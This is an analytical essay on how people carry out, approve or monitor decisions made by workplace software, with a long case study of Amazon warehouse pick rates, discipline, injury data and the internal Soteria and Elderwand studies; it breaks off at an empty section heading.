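# Taking orders from software: human oversight of automated systems in practice, and who answers for the results

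## How people come to take orders from software

In many workplaces a computer program makes a decision and a person carries it out, signs it or watches over it. In an automated warehouse, for example, an order picker stands at a station where a screen shows the next item. She takes the item from its bin, scans it and drops it in a box. Each scan stops one timer and starts another. No supervisor chooses the items or has to watch her to know how long each one takes. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* put the average picker at roughly 100 items an hour on foot and more than 300 in an automated system, which leaves less than twelve seconds for each item. The novelist and technology campaigner Cory Doctorow quoted her figures in *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI*, a February 2021 post on his blog Pluralistic.

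The picker is an *executor*, a person who carries out decisions made by software. An *approver*, such as a clerk who signs refusal letters drafted by a program, must accept or reject each decision the software proposes before it takes effect. A *monitor* watches an automated system, and her employer expects her to step in when it fails. Approving and monitoring are both forms of *human oversight*, in which a person is assigned to check, correct or stop an automated system. An *override* occurs when a person in any of the three roles departs from what the software has decided or proposed.

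Job titles are a poor guide to the roles, because a small change in the software can move a person from one role to another. Suppose a program drafts the weekly rota for a shop. At first the shop's supervisor reads each draft, alters a few shifts and publishes it, so she is an approver. Head office then changes the default, and the rota goes live at noon on Friday unless she objects. She is now a monitor, because she has to notice a bad rota and object to it. A year later head office removes the objection button because hardly anyone pressed it, and she prints the rota and pins it up. She has become an executor, though her title is the same and perhaps the company's risk register still lists her as the check on the rota. A person's role can also change when the software doesn't. An approver with 400 proposals to clear in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a proper reading takes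 ten minutes, she can do little except carry out what the program proposed.

### How common the arrangement is

*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to assign, pace, measure, reward or discipline work. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) similarly defines it as software, with or without artificial intelligence, that wholly or partly automates tasks human managers used to do. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six of them. According to its *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of the American managers said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

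The OECD attributes these high numbers to its broad definition, which counts a firm if it uses any one of fifteen tools, including programs that record working time. Surveys of workers give lower figures. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre interviewed 70,316 people across the European Union in late 2024 and early 2025. Its *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that software allocates the working hours of 24% of EU workers and the tasks of 21%. *A new world of work*, from Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, reports still lower shares, with software allocating tasks for 16% of workers, monitoring the performance of 17% and setting the hours of 10%.

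Task allocation is the closest measure of who takes orders from software, and in the two worker surveys between about one in six and one in five workers had tasks allocated this way. Workers may undercount, since they can report only the systems they know about. The managers' answers may overstate the use of such systems, because a firm with one tool in one department counts the same as a firm that runs everything by software. About 60% of the managers said that the tools improved their own decisions, mainly by giving them more information, speed and freedom to decide.

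### The reverse centaur

Doctorow calls a person in this position a *reverse centaur*. He credits "centaur" to automation theorists, who use it for a human and a machine that together do more than either could alone, such as a chess grandmaster paired with a program. In the 2021 post he reversed the term to describe a system in which the human supports the machine. His examples were warehouse pickers and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a service through which customers pay people to do small mental tasks that software cannot do.

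In 2025, Doctorow's *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* used the term "reverse centaur" again, to explain why some people find working with AI a hellish ordeal while others are delighted by it. In a speech that December, quoted in Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble* (2026), he described an Amazon delivery driver monitored by AI cameras as in effect a peripheral to the van. His book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* followed in June 2026. According to the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped, it defines a reverse centaur as a person "conscripted" to serve as a machine's assistant. The van driver must sign into at least nine apps, and AI tools continuously score their driving. Doctorow contrasts this with driving his own car, which has a lane-departure warning that he likes and can switch off.

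By 2026 he was also applying the idea to people who check a machine's output. Joshua Pauling's review in Front Porch Republic, *LLMs as the Worst of Both Worlds* (2026), cites the book's argument that nobody can do this job well, because people who review work that is usually fine lose the ability to see when it isn't. The term now covers people who carry out a machine's instructions and those who approve or monitor its output.

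The word "conscripted" in the definition assumes that the person is worse off, which needs evidence. The definition is also very wide. Publishers Weekly's notice of *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* gives an assembly-line worker as the book's example, so the term does not single out anything that software introduced. European survey data suggest that some people under software direction are worse off and that many are not. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, found more stress and less autonomy among the roughly 7% of workers who combine physical tracking with software direction. They found no significant harm among the 9%, mostly in offices, whose computer activity is monitored and whose performance is evaluated by software. Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez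 and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, report that associations with worse outcomes appear almost exclusively in central and eastern member states, while results in western ones are generally neutral. They attribute the difference to labour-market institutions.

These are associations, and a survey of this kind cannot easily separate the effect of the software from that of the jobs in which firms install it. Still, they bear on a complaint by the historian of science Anna Gielas in *Who serves whom?*, a review for the Institute of Current World Affairs. She writes that Doctorow treats the reverse centaur as a structural feature of how firms deploy AI but offers no robust comparison between countries. Doctorow could reply with the argument from his earlier 2021 post, where he attributes the problem to power and names unions as the difference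 between the good version and the bad one. On that view, a neutral result in western Europe is roughly what one should expect, and it counts only against the stronger claim that the arrangement degrades work wherever it appears.

### Why organisations build such arrangements

The first reason is usually that deciding which object to fetch next costs less to automate than fetching it. Software can make the decision with a database and a sorting rule, but fetching the object takes a hand. Warehouse robots could already carry heavy loads over long distances in 2021, but they could not do the picking. Pluralistic quotes someone who struggled to find a robot able to handle a bag of plaster of Paris, a saw blade and a five-gallon bucket of paint. A firm in that position automates the decision and keeps a person for the handling. The software is not cheap for every firm, however. Firms in the OECD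 survey that had adopted no such tools most often gave high cost as the reason.

Once a program chooses the next task for one worker, it can do so for thousands and fit their tasks together. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, a conceptual paper without data of its own, takes the ride-hailing company Uber as the standard example, since its pricing, task assignment and scoring systems adjust work and pay in real time. The program tracks the position of every car, which no driver can see from the street. This improves coordination, but a worker often cannot tell a mistaken instruction from a sensible one that rests on information she does not have. Her refusal may also disrupt the plan for other people, which gives the company a reason to discourage it.

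Software needs data to coordinate workers, and the data that show where a worker is also show how fast she works. The scan that confirms she has picked an item also records the time. The software can compare that time with a target without a supervisor, and can attach a consequence to the result, such as a lower score or a cancelled shift. Adding a consequence takes little extra work once the measurements exist, but firms do not always do it. Across the six countries in the OECD survey, 14% of managers reported tools that penalize poor performance, while 23% reported tools that reward good performance.

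The software's speed then leaves too little time for review. A manager who had to confirm 300 instructions an hour for each picker would fall behind even if they did nothing else. Bainbridge (1983) argues more generally in *Ironies of Automation* that if a decision can be fully specified, a computer can make it faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria, so the person cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules. An organisation can slow the software to the reviewer's pace, losing part of what it paid for, or let the review become a formality.

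The law sometimes forbids companies to remove people from a process altogether. The EU's 2024 platform work directive bars companies from dismissing a worker on the basis of an algorithm's decision, and national laws under it will give workers a right to human oversight, Euronews (2025) reported. Customers can also keep a person in the process. Bainbridge observed that the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component. But requiring a person does not by itself give her the time or knowledge to disagree, and an employer can meet the requirement, at least on paper, with a reviewer who clicks through without reading carefully.

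### What automation leaves for people to do

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote a five-page paper mainly about process plants and flight decks, where a computer runs normal operations and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks to which the designers may have given little thought. The operators' main tasks are to monitor the system and take over when it fails, but automation has removed the practice they need for both.

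Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. Taking over also requires knowledge of the process, which people acquire only by acting and seeing the result, and retrieve easily only if they use it often. Finally, the operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that picture, which is impossible for someone who has to act within a minute. Operators have to take over when the process is behaving strangely, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual but have neither.

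Monitoring an automated system is hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance research, particularly Norman Mackworth's 1950 work, showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Ordering the operator to keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator is also asked to judge whether the computer is doing its job properly, although the firm installed it because it does the job better than she does. At most she can say whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear how much weight her disagreement should carry.

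Bainbridge also saw that the problem could stay hidden for a generation. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day, and the plants depended on skills that these operators' successors could not be expected to have. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

She did not oppose automation. She cited a cockpit simulator study in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot when the environment was complex. Her remedies included a period of hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, alarms for rare events, and automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even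 if that is technically less efficient.

How far the argument applies beyond the control room depends on the person's role. It applies most strongly to monitors. A picker handles objects all day and keeps that skill, though she gets no practice in planning the order of her work. Whether an approver keeps her skill may depend on whether she forms her own view before looking at the proposal. Losing an ability because a machine now does the work that exercised it is called *deskilling*, and researchers have since looked for it among doctors. Doctorow claims that people who review mostly good output always stop noticing the bad, but Bainbridge derived her conclusion only for particular conditions. Pauling, who agrees with much of the book, wanted Doctorow to show his work in places, and this claim should be one of them.

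### Why individuals comply

People often follow an instruction that they suspect is wrong. A small calculation shows how this can be sensible from where they stand, and the numbers in it are only an illustration. Let *q* be the worker's probability that an instruction is wrong, *F* her own cost of following a wrong instruction, *R* the cost to her of refusing a right one, and *c* the time that a refusal takes, in the same units. If she follows, her expected cost is *qF*. If she refuses, she loses *c* in any case, and *R* as well if the instruction was right. Refusing pays only if

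*qF* > (1 − *q*)*R* + *c*.

If *q* = 0.3, *F* = 1, *R* = 2 and *c* = 0.2, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 = 1.6, so she complies even though she thinks there is a 30% chance that the instruction is wrong. The threshold for *q* is (*R* + *c*)/(*F* + *R*), which here is 2.2/3. She would have to be about 73% sure that the instruction was wrong before she had reason to refuse.

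This sum leaves out harm to other people. Suppose a wrong instruction also costs a customer 10. The total expected loss from following an instruction is then 0.3 × 11 = 3.3, about twice the cost of refusing, but the worker's own calculation is unchanged.

The employer has a lot of control over *R*. If it stops penalising honest mistakes, *R* falls to zero, the right side falls to 0.2, and the worker is better off refusing. If instead the software logs every refusal as a missed task and she incurs *R* whether she was right or wrong, the condition becomes *qF* > *R* + *c*. With the same numbers, the right side is 2.2 and the left side cannot exceed 1, so she will carry out an instruction even when she knows it is wrong (*q* = 1).

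Reliable software also makes people more likely to approve its output, though the effect is weaker. If a program errs once in a hundred cases, an approver who knows nothing else about a case starts with *q* = 0.01. Even with no penalty, a refusal that takes time worth 0.2 is worthwhile only if *F* is above 20. The rare errors of a reliable system will therefore mostly get past the approver unless something in the individual case makes her suspicious and she has time to look for it.

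Bainbridge mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She uses the story to show how much skill matters to people. It also fits the inequality, since operators who could run the plant by hand had little to lose by overriding the automation when no managers were present.

The model leaves out conscience, pride and loyalty, any of which can make a person refuse even when she will be worse off for it. More seriously, it takes *q* as given. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system fails to flag. It lowers the worker's estimate of *q* before she weighs the consequences of refusing. An employer who abolishes the penalty for refusing therefore helps only the workers who still have doubts.

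### Causing, being responsible, being accountable, being liable

When such an arrangement goes wrong, people tend to ask who did it without separating who caused the harm from who is morally responsible for it. Suppose a program directs a picker to put a heavy box on a high shelf and the box falls on a colleague. The picker caused the injury in the sense that she put the box there, and the program's instruction was also a cause. Moral responsibility belongs to whoever had a duty to prevent the accident and the means to do it. That might be the engineer who left weight out of the shelving rule, or a manager who had heard complaints about the high shelves and ignored them.

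*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. It may fall on a site director who had never heard of the shelving rule but has to answer for the site. *Liability* is the legal form of accountability. In many legal systems, a court can make an employer pay for injuries its staff cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

A program can be among the causes of an outcome, but it cannot bear the consequences, so some person or organisation has to be accountable. People's roles affect who that is. An approver's signature ties her to a decision even if she had only ten seconds to make it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. It is also possible that no one is blamed, and Front Porch Republic uses the phrase "accountability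 sink" for an arrangement that insulates people from the effects of their own decisions in this way.

In the OECD survey, 28% of managers who used algorithmic management tools reported that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, making this the most common concern. Under the OECD's AI principles, the organisations and individuals who develop, deploy or operate a system should be accountable for its proper functioning. In the case of the fallen box, that includes the software supplier, the warehouse company and arguably the picker, but it leaves open how much responsibility each should bear.

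## Amazon's warehouses: work paced and assigned by software

Amazon employs more than 740,000 people in over 1,000 American warehouses, and many of them follow instructions from software for an entire ten-hour shift. The software chooses the next item, times the work and flags those who fall behind. Amazon has studied whether the pace injures people. The majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), then chaired by Bernie Sanders, made some of those studies public in *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024).

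The staff heard from nearly 500 current and former workers and interviewed 135 of them. Amazon supplied no emails and only 285 documents, almost half of which were training materials for first-aid staff. The account of daily conditions therefore depends heavily on testimony. People who answer a senator's appeal for stories are not a random sample, and the staff argue a case against the company throughout. The injury rates, however, come from records that Amazon files with the federal safety regulator, and the account of the internal studies comes mostly from Amazon's own documents.

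### A picker's shift

In a robotic warehouse, a picker starts by scanning her badge at a workstation. Low robots carry tall shelving units, called pods, to the station. She picks out the items shown on her screen, and a packer boxes them. The next pod often follows immediately. In a warehouse without these robots, she follows a handheld scanner's directions through the shelves.

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how the scans become a record of the worker. Over two years, Cheon followed three online communities run by Amazon warehouse workers and interviewed 16 of their members. Items, shelves, bins and badges carry barcodes, so each scan shows who handled what, where and when. Some interviewees learned only by accident that managers knew their speed from these scans. One worker asked in his first week how managers could know how many packages he had done.

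A worker's *rate* is the number of items she handles in an hour. The target varies with the site, the job and the season. Pickers at robotic sites told the Senate HELP Committee's staff that Amazon expected 350 or even 450 items an hour, and people who heat-seal small parcels reported 600, or one every six seconds. In the online discussions that Cheon and Erickson followed, workers put the standard for a new picker at just over 200, rising to 420 in peak season.

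Amazon uses *takt time*, a manufacturing term for the pace needed to meet demand, to mean the average time between one scan and the next. One worker told the Senate HELP Committee's staff that he had to average 13 seconds or less, and that any pause to stretch, use the toilet or deal with a faulty machine counted against him. Another had seven seconds. A packer near St. Louis received a card that allowed her 37 seconds to tape, fill and label a box, whether it held one item or thirty. Her target was 80 boxes an hour, which would take about 49 minutes at that pace and leave about 11 minutes for everything else.

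The third measure covers time when a worker isn't scanning. *Unknown idle time* accrues when she has been logged out for a total of at least 30 minutes without a valid reason, or is logged in but inactive. If it passes an hour in one shift, Amazon records *time off task*. Amazon's 2020 definition was stricter and started the count after five minutes without a scan.

These measures work only for jobs that produce scans. The system does not record the work of a runner who brings empty bins to the pickers, so a manager enters it by hand. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees trained new staff and had to enter a code to record that work, because otherwise the system would have shown her doing nothing.

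A low work rate can start the disciplinary process before any manager has noticed it. Each week Amazon's system compares a worker's rate with those of colleagues doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% may receive a written warning, and repeated warnings end in dismissal. Amazon told the Senate HELP Committee's staff that it dismisses very few people this way. It also said that the process covers only a minority of its fulfilment-centre workers: entry-level staff who have spent at least five hours that week in an eligible job and have worked 160 hours in all.

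A ranking of this kind has no fixed pass mark. In a group of 200 pickers, ten are always in the slowest 5%, even if everyone speeds up by a tenth. In 2020 Amazon softened this by warning these workers only if their rate was also no more than half the target, but the Senate staff could not tell whether that condition still applied.

The moving pass mark helps explain a long dispute over whether Amazon's targets count as quotas. Amazon has repeatedly denied that it has quotas or requires particular speeds. On a visit to a warehouse in Maryland, the staff saw a whiteboard listing the expected rate for each job. Amazon now uses the phrase "fixed quotas", which arguably doesn't cover a target that changes with the season or a ranking against colleagues, but a worker who falls short of either can still get a warning.

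Managers review some of what the software flags, which makes them approvers. Cheon and Erickson's interviewees use "bridging" to mean a worker's explanation for a gap in her scans. A manager who accepts the explanation clears the record. Several workers said the result depended on how well they got on with the manager, and one said the same gap could lead to a warning or to no action.

One record Amazon gave the Senate HELP Committee shows such a review. A worker in a one-million-square-foot warehouse had 48 minutes of unknown idle time and explained that they had needed the toilet several times. The manager allowed 14 minutes for this and issued a written warning for the other 34. Because a person heard the explanation and made the decision, the ban on discipline by software alone that the committee's staff want Congress to adopt would not have changed the outcome. In two other cases, more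 than ten days passed between the idle time and the conversation about it. Some workers now time themselves or carry a notebook so they can answer questions about a shift they would otherwise have forgotten.

The managers who review workers are under pressure too. At several sites, junior managers get instructions from software to find the slowest workers on each shift and question them. In a screenshot of one such audit, the manager is instructed to ask a worker what her target is. The correct answers are 250 items an hour and a takt time of 12 seconds. Managers whose site misses its targets must explain why to their superiors. One manager told the staff that the audits felt like forcing people to work harder when they might just be having a bad day.

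### Working round the software

The previous section's inequality suggests that an executor will rarely refuse an instruction openly if the employer penalises refusals. When Amazon's workers depart from their instructions, they often do so in ways that leave the record looking normal. Cheon and Erickson call these methods "tricks", which is the workers' own word.

Some workarounds raise a worker's measured rate. If a picker's scanner sends her on a long, scattered route, she can log out and wait five minutes. The system gives the route to someone else, and she probably gets a better one when she logs back in. In "virtual picking", a worker with a printer on her cart prints the barcodes for an item and its shelf and scans them in one place, which saves her walking to the shelf for each scan. A worker with ten copies of a book scans the book and the shelf ten times, then shelves the pile at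 once. Another does a large batch of chocolate bars first, to build up a margin for the slower popcorn machines.

Workers use other tricks to get a little rest. Pickers open a menu screen before they go to the toilet, because time on that screen doesn't count towards the gap between scans. When a worker is away from their station, a friend at the next one shelves an item for them every two or three minutes. Before a break, pickers leave one item ready for its final scan so that they can register activity as soon as they return.

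These practices differ in who bears the consequences. Virtual picking may save effort, though a miscount would put an error into the inventory. A worker who logs out of a bad route leaves it for a colleague, whose rate then falls. When a neighbour scans on someone's behalf, the data record the pause as continuous work, so an engineer who used those data to set a safe pace would set it too high.

Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks through the sociologist Michael Burawoy's idea of a *work game*, in which workers make tedious work bearable by trying to beat its targets and so end up helping the employer meet them. They argue that most of the tricks serve Amazon's interest in high rates, so the company is unlikely to stop them. They interviewed sixteen people recruited from online forums, thirteen of them in their twenties, which is enough to establish that the tricks exist and how they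 work, but not how common they are.

Workers can do worse when they depart from software's instructions. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022), Sun and colleagues studied warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where software tells packers which box to use and how to fill it. The packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which on average made packing slower. Some packers had information that the software lacked and found a better solution, while others changed the plan because it was too fiddly to carry out.

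The researchers then trained a program to predict when packers would switch to a larger box, and had the software prescribe the larger box from the start in those cases. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new or the old method. For the packages the program singled out, the new method reduced switching from 29.5% to 23.8% and packing time by 4.5%. Alibaba sped up the work by using packers' overrides to improve the plan, without telling anyone to hurry.

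Workers may also prefer software to a human boss. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports a 15-day experiment in another Alibaba warehouse. Half the pickers got their lists from a machine and half from a person, although the same rule assigned the lists in both groups. The machine group rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation and picked 16% to 18% more efficiently. One possible reason is that a person handing out lists can have favourites, or seem to. However, the experiment covered only the handing out of tasks, not a ranking that threatens the slowest workers with dismissal, and it did not measure injuries.

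### What the injury records show

American employers must record any work injury that leads to time off, lighter duties or treatment beyond first aid. The usual injury rate is the number of these cases per 200,000 hours worked, which is equivalent to 100 full-time workers for a year. Senate HELP Committee staff calculated Amazon's 2023 rate as 6.54. The official averages were 4.8 for all warehouses and 5.4 for those with at least 1,000 employees.

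Amazon prefers to be compared only with large warehouses, which puts its injury rate about 21% above their average. The staff object that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses in the data are that large. They add that Amazon runs 168 of the country's 255 large warehouses and employs nearly 80% of the people who work in them, so the company is mostly being compared with itself. In a hypothetical case where Amazon's large warehouses had a rate of 6 and everyone else's had a rate of 3, the average would be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4. Amazon's rate would then be 11% above average, even though it was twice its competitors' rate.

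The staff found that Amazon's rate was nearly double the average for non-Amazon warehouses in each year from 2017 to 2023. They put its 2023 rate 31% above the average for the whole industry, including Amazon, but the rates they print, 6.54 for Amazon and 4.8 for the industry, give 36%. The discrepancy may arise because the 31% comes from the regulator's site records and the 4.8 from a separate official survey.

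Amazon also points to improvement, and its rate did fall 27%, from 9.01 in 2019 to 6.54 in 2023. The staff reply that 2019 was unusually bad, with a rate 24% higher than in 2017. That implies a rate of about 7.3 in 2017, so the fall from 2017 to 2023 was roughly 10%.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the software. Amazon may handle different goods from its competitors, promise faster delivery or hire more newcomers, and the staff did not adjust for any of these factors. The accuracy of the records is also in dispute. The staff suspect that Amazon's on-site first-aid centres delay referrals to doctors, which keeps some injuries out of the count. If so, the true gap is wider than the records show.

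*Lucy and the chocolate factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2024) compares Amazon's own warehouses with and without robots, using yearly injury records from 141 fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. Robotics was associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones, an increase the paper attributes at least partly to the faster pace. Robots take over the long walks and much of the heavy lifting, leaving pickers with faster, more repetitive work.

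The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*. Workers at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting" and better than at the older warehouses, but they also reported pick rates two to three times as high in some cases. The excess of non-severe injuries grew in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, which is consistent with pace being a cause.

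Two earlier investigations seem to contradict the favorable part of this result. Reveal, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2020 that serious injuries were about 50% more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its others. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of trade unions, put the serious-injury rate for 2021 at 7.3 per 100 workers in robotic warehouses, 28% higher than the 5.7 in comparable warehouses without robots.

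Much of the conflict may come from different definitions of a serious injury. Reveal and the unions count an injury as serious if the worker misses work or has to go on lighter duties. Burtch and colleagues call an injury severe only if the worker misses work, and George Mason University's account confirms that they classify cases leading to light duty or reassignment as non-severe. A strained shoulder that puts a picker on light duty for three weeks is therefore serious only under the first definition.

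Both results can be true. Suppose a conventional warehouse has ten injuries, three that cause missed work and seven that lead to light duty. By the estimates from Burtch and colleagues, a similar robotic site would have 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 of the first kind and 7 × 1.77 = 12.4 of the second, or 14.2 in total. A researcher who counts both kinds as serious would find 42% more serious injuries at the robotic site, while one who counts only those that cause missed work would find 40% fewer. The combined figure is higher at the robotic site whenever fewer than about 66% of the injuries at the conventional site cause missed work.

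The definitions are therefore enough to explain why one side found a rise and the other a fall, though they may not be the only reason. Burtch and colleagues estimated a statistical association across warehouses over five years, while Reveal and the unions compared average rates, and the unions used a later year. The non-severe group may also include injuries that needed a doctor but no change of duties, which the other two counts leave out.

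An injury that would otherwise count as severe counts as non-severe if the employer finds light work for the injured picker. If robotic sites do this more often, some of the 40% fall is a change in how the company handles injuries. Injuries classed as non-severe are also not always minor. A worker near St. Louis told the Senate HELP Committee's staff that she fell on a loose mat and that first-aid staff gave her ibuprofen and sent her back to work. The company's preferred clinic then diagnosed a strained hip. Two years after the fall, she had spinal surgery.

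A warehouse could in principle keep the robots that carry the shelves and lower the rate required of workers at the station. Amazon's own researchers proposed something close to that. OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites the MIT professor Thomas Kochan, who argues that firms should design the technology and the jobs together and involve workers from the start.

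### Project Soteria

In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, injuries at Amazon's warehouses fell to about 40% below their 2019 level. In 2020 the company set up Project Soteria to find out why. The team examined more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 variables, including staffing levels, the weight people lifted and the number of disciplinary warnings. Amazon had never before done a comprehensive causal analysis of its injuries, according to the Soteria papers, which the Senate HELP Committee obtained in part.

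Injury risk rose with customer demand, the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight she lifted. It also rose with discipline, and at some sites it doubled after a worker's first warning for slowness. The team suspected that stress and fear of dismissal were responsible. In March 2020, Amazon had paused such warnings and given workers unlimited unpaid time off until May. Soteria found that both changes had helped. For an average full-time employee, each additional 15 hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

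The team asked to keep the pause on warnings while it continued its research, and to test more generous time off at selected sites. Senior managers refused. They wanted more detailed proposals for reducing injuries without slowing the work or delaying deliveries.

The evidence behind the request was suggestive but had weaknesses. The pandemic also changed demand, who came to work and much else in the same weeks. Sore workers who can take a day off freely may rest instead of reporting an injury, so part of the fall could reflect fewer reports rather than fewer injuries, though early rest may well prevent injuries too. Amazon reinstated speed-related discipline in October 2020, and its annual injury rate rose from 6.59 in 2020 to 7.64 in 2021. The rise fits Soteria's theory, but other conditions had changed then too.

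In August 2020 the team proposed the smaller change of warning the slowest 3% instead of the slowest 5%. Amazon adopted this when it resumed discipline, but later returned to 5%. This is an exception to the staff's broader statement that Amazon provided no evidence of adopting any of the recommendations.

Soteria's next task was to find the fastest pace that would not increase injuries, a problem one of its reports called the "injury-productivity trade-off". It calculated that pickers at robotic sites could go from 282 items an hour to 341 without increasing injuries, but only if Amazon also increased unpaid time off by more than 600%, staffed the sites fully and issued far more warnings. The report included this last condition even though it associated warnings with injuries. The Senate staff found no sign that Amazon adopted the plan.

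Between April and June 2021, a warehouse in Washington State moved pickers to another job for at least a quarter of each shift. Musculoskeletal injuries, meaning damage to muscles, joints, tendons or nerves, fell by 50%. The picking rate dropped from 300 to 260 an hour at first, but ended above 300. This was a short trial at one site, but it suggests that a safer arrangement need not be slower for long. Amazon says publicly that it uses some job rotation, but several workers told the staff that managers applied it inconsistently or rotated people only between the jobs with the most injuries.

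By 2022, the team wanted to add a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before a new pod arrived at a picker's station. Amazon's head of workplace safety had already asked another internal group, Core AI, to check Soteria's work. Core AI's economists, engineers and scientists reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that workers who averaged 250 items an hour had little more than half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that slower workers might have more "frailty", which it defined as an "intrinsic likelihood of injury". It advised against the trial of slower pods, and Amazon dropped the trial.

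Core AI compared different people, whereas the proposal concerned what happens to the same people when the work slows down. An experienced picker may handle 250 items safely while a newcomer struggles with 100 and gets hurt, but that doesn't mean a pause between pods would leave either of them worse off. The group could not follow individuals over time, and it acknowledged that some people in its data may have been slow because they were already injured. One worker told the Senate staff that he went from 212 picks an hour to 55 after a shoulder injury. Core AI also had no data on targets, and noted that people with high targets might rush and injure themselves more.

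Amazon has told the committee that Core AI found flaws in Soteria's methods. Austin Nichols of Core AI later testified that Soteria had failed to control for other factors and that he did not accept its claim about the pause in discipline. These are reasonable objections to an observational study, but they apply about equally to Core AI's own study. The staff add that Core AI examined only the slower pods, and that its report came two years after managers had rejected the first proposals on productivity grounds. The trial that Amazon cancelled could have helped settle the disagreement.

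The company instead tested holding safety meetings every two weeks, rather than once a month, for people in their first six months. It concluded that this reduced musculoskeletal injuries. Workers told the staff that the videos shown at such meetings demonstrate movements that nobody has time to do.

### Project Elderwand

Around 2021, another Amazon team ran Project Elderwand to find out how many times a picker at a robotic site could repeat the same movement before the strain on the lower back became excessive. The team set an upper limit of 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift and found that pickers averaged 2,398, with more than 3,000 a day at some sites.

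The Senate HELP Committee's staff subtract two half-hour breaks from a ten-hour shift and count nine hours of work, so the limit of 1,940 items works out to 216 an hour. Several pickers reported a target of 350 an hour. Over nine hours that is 3,150 items, which is 62% above the limit, as the staff state. Dividing the limit by all ten hours would give 194 items an hour and put the target 80% above it.

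| | Items an hour | Items in nine working hours | Above the limit by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderwand's limit | 216 | 1,940 | – |
| Average picker | 266 | 2,398 | 24% |
| Busy sites | 333 | 3,000 | 55% |
| Target that three pickers reported | 350 | 3,150 | 62% |
| Target that one picker reported | 450 | 4,050 | 109% |

The 62% figure is based on what workers said they were supposed to do. Amazon's own figure for what pickers did is lower but still above the limit.

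It is less clear how many injuries the limit would prevent. The team estimated that it would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal injury by 19.1%. Cutting 2,398 items to 1,940 is also a 19.1% reduction, which suggests that the team assumed risk falls in proportion to repetitions. Elsewhere it reported that injury risk rises by 0.7% to 0.9% for every additional 100 items in a shift. If those are relative increases, removing 458 items would lower the risk by only 3% or 4%, though the limit may still have been worthwhile.

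Elderwand's enforcement method is unusual because it would have used algorithmic management to slow people down. Amazon already had a program that interrupted work once an hour to suggest 30 seconds of stretching or breathing. Under the proposal, the software would track each picker's pace, and if she was on course to exceed 1,940 items, it would stop assigning tasks until she had taken a break. A picker who is afraid of falling behind may skip a suggested break, but when the software assigns no items, she has nothing to pick and no target to meet.

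The team recommended a "pre-pilot" to look for disruption to operations, rather than a full trial, because it feared a "huge operational impact" if 25 sites began at once. It said the pre-pilot's sample would be too small to show an effect on injuries.

Amazon says that it ran the pre-pilot and that the tool failed. Its lawyers cite testimony that the software could not enforce the limit because of how it sampled the work. In the same proceedings, the company's senior manager for ergonomics, who the lawyers say led Elderwand, testified that he did not know whether the pre-pilot took place. The committee asked for further documents and received none.

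Even if the software cannot enforce a limit of 1,940, that may still be the right limit, and Amazon could have reduced the target by other means. The company says it chose other ways to lower the risk. It also kept the hourly reminders, although, according to one of its own documents, they had not reduced recorded musculoskeletal injuries.

The staff conclude that Amazon knowingly accepted injuries in exchange for speed. The papers do show managers rejecting safety proposals because of their effect on productivity. It is harder to establish what the company did afterwards, because the staff had only eight internal documents about speed and injuries, and they learned of the two projects from testimony in a Washington State case. The staff saw no evidence of a change, which does not prove that there was none, though Amazon was free to produce such evidence.

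### Citations, quotas and duties

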